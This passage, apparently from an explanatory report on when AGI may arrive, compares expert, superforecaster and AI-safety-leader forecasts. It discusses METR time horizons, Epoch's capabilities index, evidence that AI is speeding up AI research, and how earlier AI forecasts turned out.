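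The same economists expected larger changes in work. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The median economist expected this to fall to 58.3% by 2050, mostly because of factors such as ageing, and to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario, they found about a 14% chance that the rate would fall below 45%. A government planning income support needs to know about that possibility, which the median doesn't show.

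### What AI safety leaders expect

People who work on preventing catastrophes from AI expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in this field, asked attendees when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not it had actually been adopted. The median date for a 50% chance was 2033 among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. The median date for a 25% chance was 2030, but only 48 people answered that question.

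That is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median, and the definitions don't obviously explain the gap. The summit's definition includes physical jobs, and several attendees said they would have given earlier dates without them. But it also counts machines that aren't on the market yet and allows for nearly 10% of jobs that machines still can't do, both of which would tend to make the dates earlier.

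The choice of respondents probably explains more. The organisers invited people who had chosen to spend their careers preparing for AGI, and someone who believes it is a century away has little reason to do that. The attendees have thought about the subject far more than most researchers, which may make their reasons worth hearing. But they read one another's work and attend the same meetings, so their 59 opinions are not independent evidence that AGI is near.

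### Comparing the groups

The forecasts below address different questions. The first three rows give dates for AGI, and the rest concern the rapid scenario at the end of 2030.

| Group | Definition or question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a system on the market outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
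| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could fully automate more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Share of the panel that will choose the rapid scenario as the best match | 23% of the panel, which is not a probability |
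| Economists, October 2025–February 2026 | Chance that a panel of experts would judge the rapid scenario the best match | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters, October 2025–February 2026 | Same as economists | 12.6% |
| Public, October 2025–February 2026 | Same as economists | 18.1% |

The lowest forecasts may be the most useful evidence for the argument's first premise, that there is a serious chance of early arrival. The superforecasters in the study by Karger and colleagues were the group most sceptical of rapid progress, yet they gave it about a one in eight chance by the end of 2030. Few of them had an obvious professional reason to exaggerate. Their record comes from short-range questions about geopolitics, and it isn't clear how well that skill carries over to a new technology. Even so, a one in eight chance is enough to support the premise.

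### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within them

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in LEAP's pooled forecasts comes from disagreement between people and how much from each person's own uncertainty. They did this by dividing up the variance, a standard measure of spread:

total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of people's central forecasts

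Suppose one person expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and another expects 26%, each with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Each person's variance is 8 squared, or 64. Their central forecasts are each 8 points from the average of 18%, which adds another 64. Their individual uncertainty and their disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance.

LEAP's results closely match this example. Across the questions in the first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. If the experts came to agree but stayed just as unsure, about half the variance would therefore remain. In the example, if both people settled on 18% with the same uncertainty as before, the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall from about 11 points to 8.

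Published ranges often show either the typical expert's own uncertainty or the disagreement between experts, but not both. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 for AGI reflects the typical expert's own uncertainty, and pooling everyone's probabilities would probably widen it. The middle half of the safety leaders gave dates between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI, but that range shows only how much their medians differ, not how uncertain each leader is. One person's uncertainty can span a much longer period. In a January 2026 forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 but did not reach 90% until 2195.

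Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about whether AI will become that capable. Even if these experts learned exactly how fast AI will progress, they would still disagree widely about how much the economy will grow and how many people will have jobs.

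## Why forecasters expect progress to continue, speed up or slow

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive are based on how fast AI has been improving, adjusted for anything the forecaster thinks will speed progress up or slow it down. Forecasters who agree about past progress can still give dates decades apart because they disagree about how fast it will be from now on.

### Extending METR's time horizon

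METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and running the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took on each task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In late 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports.

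In METR's original study, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Featured Research* describes later work that found broadly similar rates of improvement on nine benchmarks in areas such as maths, robotics and self-driving. Growth on METR's own tasks has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The choice between these two rates matters a great deal. Suppose that the best model had a horizon of 16 hours at the start of April 2026. The wait for a longer horizon is then:

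months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 16 hours)

| Target | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours (about six months' work) | 6.0 | Late 2029 | Early 2028 |
| 10,000 hours (about five years' work) | 9.3 | Late 2031 | Early 2029 |

The gap between the two answers grows with the target, from 20 months to more than two and a half years. An error in the starting point changes the dates less. If the model's true horizon was 8 hours, each date moves back by one doubling, which is seven months at most. Requiring 80% success delays the dates more, by 3.4 doublings if the 80% horizon stays as far behind as it was for Opus 4.5. That is about one year at the fast rate and two at the slow one.

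METR's measurements also stop being reliable at about 16 hours. By May 2026, METR said only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains the problem using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. With so few failures, METR could not put a firm upper limit on the model's ability, and a little luck on a few long tasks could move the estimate by hours. The evidence for the faster doubling time therefore comes partly from METR's least reliable measurements.

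Harder tasks would fix that problem, but METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, and their answers are easier to check. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, METR looked at code that AI agents had written for a well-known programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. So a model with a 1,000-hour horizon might still fail at many jobs that take a person six months.

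### Epoch's capabilities index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks and keep measuring progress after models have mastered the easier ones.

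Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 17-point gain in public releases over the 13 months after GPT-5 was roughly on trend.

Points on the index have no natural meaning, so equal gains need not be equal improvements, just as going from 100 to 110 on an IQ test need not be the same improvement as going from 130 to 140. Anyone who says that progress on the index has doubled in speed assumes that a point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down.

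In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI capability. Progress on three sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, rose steadily. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of task. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace harder to detect.

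A new training method can raise the growth rate once, and the higher rate lasts as long as companies keep finding ways to exploit the method. A single increase is no reason for forecasters to expect the rate to keep rising.

### Computing power, money and running costs

Companies improve their models by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Forecasters multiply the amount of computing power by the efficiency of the methods to get "effective compute". If a company's computing power grows fourfold in a year and its methods become 2.5 times as efficient, its effective compute grows tenfold, which is about the recent rate according to *METR Time Horizons*.

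If a shortage of chips or electricity then cut annual growth in computing power from fourfold to 1.5-fold, effective compute would grow 3.75-fold a year, and the next tenfold increase would take 21 months instead of 12. If time horizons keep pace with effective compute, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 6.3, close to METR's original figure of seven. The real slowdown could be larger, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

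Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so orders already placed largely determine the supply of chips and power for the next year or two. Physical limits are therefore a stronger reason to expect slower growth around 2030 than in 2027.

Another limit is on the growth of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying many more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total does. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this will slow progress in 2026 or 2027. High-quality text is also limited, though companies can partly compensate by generating tasks whose answers software can check.

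More computing power also needs more money, and so far sales have grown quickly enough to attract it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth rose even with neither company speeding up.

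The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of running models has been rising exponentially along with the length of the tasks they can do, and that the hourly cost of some models is now close to that of a human worker. If so, some record time horizons were reached at a price few customers would pay. But the price of a fixed level of ability has been falling fast. If it falls by 90% a year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $10 in two years. At that rate, running costs would delay the use of a new capability by a year or two rather than prevent it.

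### How a coding speed-up becomes a date

AI could also speed up progress by doing AI research, because better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has built a forecasting model around this feedback. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

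The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. Nobody knows what horizon such a system would need, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to the speed-up that AI gives programmers. In the simplest version of their method, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference.

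Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a speed-up of 2. He also estimated that the amount by which the speed-up exceeded 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. That amount therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

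Each input is open to dispute. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the present speed-up is 1.2 instead of 2, and early 2030 if the doubling time is ten months instead of five.

The low figure of 1.2 comes from a randomised trial in which METR (2026) recruited 57 software developers, had them list their planned tasks, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. According to Lifland and colleagues, the trial found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these are too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an internal survey in April. *My picture of the present in AI*, written that spring, estimated 1.6 for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

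Kokotajlo's doubling time is a judgement too. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had inflated the later figure. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

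Their full forecasts for the automated coder, which assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, were:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people built the model together, but the dates by which they would be 90% sure still differ by 40 years. Their views also change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

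### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also spend time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, ten hours of work takes 6.25 hours, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even if programming took no time, the researcher would only be twice as fast.

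Researchers may get around this limit by changing how they work. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, code output could only have doubled. Kwa inferred that Anthropic's researchers were probably more than twice as productive, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. One reply was that code that is easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case much of the extra code adds little.

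METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is stronger evidence, because METR could see unreleased models and internal data. It is the source of the estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

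That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, Infobae reports.

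Much of the acceleration doesn't show up in publicly released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at those models could reasonably see a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, which fits the steady growth of Epoch's public index. The case for a lasting speedup depends on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released.

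METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but calls this guess very uncertain. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom makes contributions on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought.

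Anthropic broadly accepts METR's findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He said METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but that development could speed up further by default. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

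In early 2026 a forecaster could reasonably say that the feedback was weak. METR's assessment has since made that harder to defend for Anthropic, but the assessment covers no other company, and most of the best evidence is secret.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds from public data that people are discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. It finds no dramatic change in the discovery of optimisations, which are more efficient ways to do a computation. Optimisation is the closest of the three to what makes AI training more efficient, so this is some evidence against strong feedback. However, AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep such discoveries secret, so public data may miss them.

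### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway process, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement makes research 30% faster but the next requires 50% more work. The second then takes 13.8 months and the third 16, so progress slows even though AI helps more each time. If each improvement instead makes research 50% faster and the next requires 30% more work, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

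Nobody has measured these two percentages well enough to say which is larger. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion, which changed several times as its staff learned more.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment. They consider another milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds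 of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then used several methods to get a date:

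| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

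The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent because they all rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. A mistake in either would shift several of the dates at once.

The last method is especially sensitive to error in the 1.7 figure. Even under the August model's most aggressive settings, it discards more than 96% of the simulated futures and keeps those with the fastest feedback. That is appropriate if the figure is accurate. But if Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR says would not surprise it, AI's contribution is about 1.2 and the filter has kept the wrong futures. Because the measurement is so noisy and contradicts the model so strongly, a careful forecaster should attribute some of the discrepancy to measurement error. Lifland and colleagues considered why their model had gone wrong but reached no firm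 conclusion.

The forecast date also depends heavily on the modeller's choices, and a different model can give a much later one. In February 2026, Kwa simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. He did this before METR's assessment, which would presumably bring his date forward.

### The case that something is missing

Some researchers doubt that continuing these trends will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that systems trained mainly to predict text don't learn how the physical world works and so can't plan reliably within it. He thinks human-level AI will need a different design. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that they need to be combined with rule-based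 reasoning.

If either is right, the time horizon could keep doubling for years without bringing AGI much closer, because METR's tasks are the kind that current methods handle best. The date of AGI's arrival would then depend on when someone makes a breakthrough, which is hard to predict from past growth rates.

Later results have weakened some versions of this case. Epoch's index rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, contrary to predictions that language models were about to plateau. The claim that these models can only rearrange what people have already written is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical results and software vulnerabilities that METR counted. The best systems now also learn by trial and error, write and run programs, and check their own results, which arguably brings them closer to what Marcus recommended than pure text predictors were.

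The objection about judgement has held up better. When models designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, and reliable work in the physical world remains a separate problem. Ord's argument about costs also still stands, though it is mainly a reason to expect a delay. These results show that AI is improving fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. They don't show that a breakthrough is necessary, because we would see the same pattern if the other skills were simply going to arrive later.

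### What would tell these views apart

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three outcomes as plausible without choosing between them: progress could slow or level off by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

Once Anthropic releases the models METR saw, which should be soon, outsiders can test whether they are as far above the old trend as Anthropic's index implies. If they are, and other companies' models show the same jump, it will be much harder to dismiss the jump as an artifact of the index. Tests with messy goals and no automatic scoring would help assess LeCun's and Marcus's objections, particularly if models began to improve on these tests as quickly as on coding. A period of slower growth in computing power would help show what drives progress.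 Progress should slow too if computing power is the main driver, and should hold up better if AI is finding more efficient methods by itself.

The forecasts for 2027 are the easiest to check. If the leading companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of that year, most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used will have failed. However, their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and several AI companies called for one in the autumn of 2026. If those companies do slow down, missing the 2027 date would not show whether the forecast was wrong.

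## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s. If their forecasts have mostly erred in one direction, anyone using a current forecast should correct for that bias.

The oldest forecasts were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

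For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. Experts gave similar dates to non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to the newer ones. If human-level AI always seems to be about 20 years away, forecasters probably aren't basing their dates on evidence about AI.

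The failed forecasts are weaker evidence of over-optimism than they seem. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet by any demanding definition, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early. A forecast made in 1970 that it would arrive in 2100 may turn out to be just as wrong, but we can't check it yet.

### Test scores since 2021

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, because most can be compared with results within a few years. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. The forecasts were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023. Steinhardt's own forecasts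 for 2023 were close. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, and the result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was slightly above his median for that test.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

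| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

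LEAP's panellists made similar mistakes three years later. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that this score was based on only 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Solving five is progress, but less than the five years' worth that the forecast would imply.

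*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps on a different set of problems. Both figures are far above 14%.

When LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. This one model accounted for most of the increase that panellists had expected over eight months.

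Forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, have been both too high and too low. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, whose median forecast for the best score at the end of the year was 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the actual score at 40.7%. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from 15 people was 65.7%. In August 2025, Todd joined the LEAP panel and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. By September 2026 the best score was 94%.

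| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Steinhardt's contest | MATH: 12.7% by June 2022 | About 50% | Too slow |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs): 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity contests): 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
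| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI revenue: $16 billion a year by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus, 15 people | FrontierMath: 65.7% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Too fast |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Revenue of largest AI company: $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| August 2025 | Todd, for LEAP | FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
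| November–December 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard): 14% in 2026 | 33% around the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% time horizon: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Probably too slow |

### Revenue and the *AI 2027* scenario

Even people who expected fast progress underestimated AI companies' revenue. Half of the respondents to the AI Digest survey expected HLMI by 2030, yet revenue at the end of 2025 was almost twice their median forecast.

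Part of the error came from the survey, which gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

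An outdated starting figure can also hide an overestimate of growth. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. But the panellists started from LEAP's outdated figure of 2%, so they expected the share to double. If the correct starting figure was 4.1%, the share grew by only about 40%, and the panellists overestimated its growth even though their forecast for the end of 2025 was too low.

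Lifland and colleagues, two of whom helped to write *AI 2027*, compared the scenario with events in August 2026 and judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that *AI 2027* places two years after its publication in April 2025 would instead happen after 27 to 34 months, between mid-2027 and early 2028.

That calculation holds only if the ratio stays the same. Events in the scenario speed up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over AI research, so a good match with the slower part doesn't test the faster part. The authors also assessed their own predictions. However, they wrote *AI 2027* as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so real progress could lag behind the scenario even if those median dates were not too early.

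### Todd's comparison

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that if a leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. Of his own five formal forecasts for LEAP, three fell within the range he had given and the other two greatly underestimated progress.

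Todd's most striking example is from mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, although formally checking it could take several years.

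Todd chose which forecasts to compare and gave a lot of space to maths, coding and revenue, where AI has most exceeded expectations. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that others underestimated progress supports his position. He is open about his mistakes, which makes the comparison more credible, but a sceptic could have picked other questions and reached a milder conclusion.

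Forecasts that were too slow also show up sooner in this comparison than forecasts that were too fast. If someone in 2025 predicted a score for 2030 and a model reached it in 2026, we already know that the forecast was too slow. We can't know that a forecast for 2030 was too fast until 2030. Old predictions of human-level AI have the opposite problem, since only the ones that gave too early a date have failed so far.

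### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

Company leaders' bold public predictions have a worse record than Todd's summary might suggest. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), published on a little-known website, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code. The website also counted Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a failure, but that grade is debatable because some companies were already using coding agents that year.

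The website records what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be exaggerated. Company leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. A reader of Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* objected that investors press them to give the shortest timelines they can.

Todd's rule for company leaders is hard to extend to AGI because we can't tell from predictions about the next six months whether to add a fixed delay or multiply the predicted time. Something promised in six months that takes 18 is 12 months late and takes three times as long as promised. If a leader says AGI is three years away, adding 12 months gives four years, while multiplying by three gives nine.

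Predictions of job losses have also been too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and employ them. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at did better on the wider economy, correctly expecting that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Slow adoption can explain why forecasters underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise but were about right on the economy. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a LEAP superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Capabilities grow faster than people put them to use, as companies work through cities and regulations one at a time.

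An older set of forecasts fits this pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored forecasts on 69 AI questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but that could easily be chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI, since one covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

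Researchers' forecasts of concrete milestones also look reasonable. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked about 32 of them, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the answers after the release of ChatGPT and judged that researchers, as a group, had got the pace about right.

### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the date of AGI

Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who in 2025 put his median date for AGI at around 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI. If AI systems beat a benchmark three years earlier than forecast, Lifland has a good reason to bring his AGI date forward, but Erdil may have almost none.

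Chess shows how Erdil could be right. Many early researchers thought that a machine able to beat the world champion would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, but it could only play chess. Today's models are far more general, but the tests used to measure them, such as METR's tasks, still leave out much of what people do at work.

So far, accuracy on short-range questions hasn't shown whose long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 about equally well. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. Neither result shows that the people with late AGI dates are right.

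### Why several misses may count as one

The four AI results in the Persuasion Tournament seem to be damning for the superforecasters. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000

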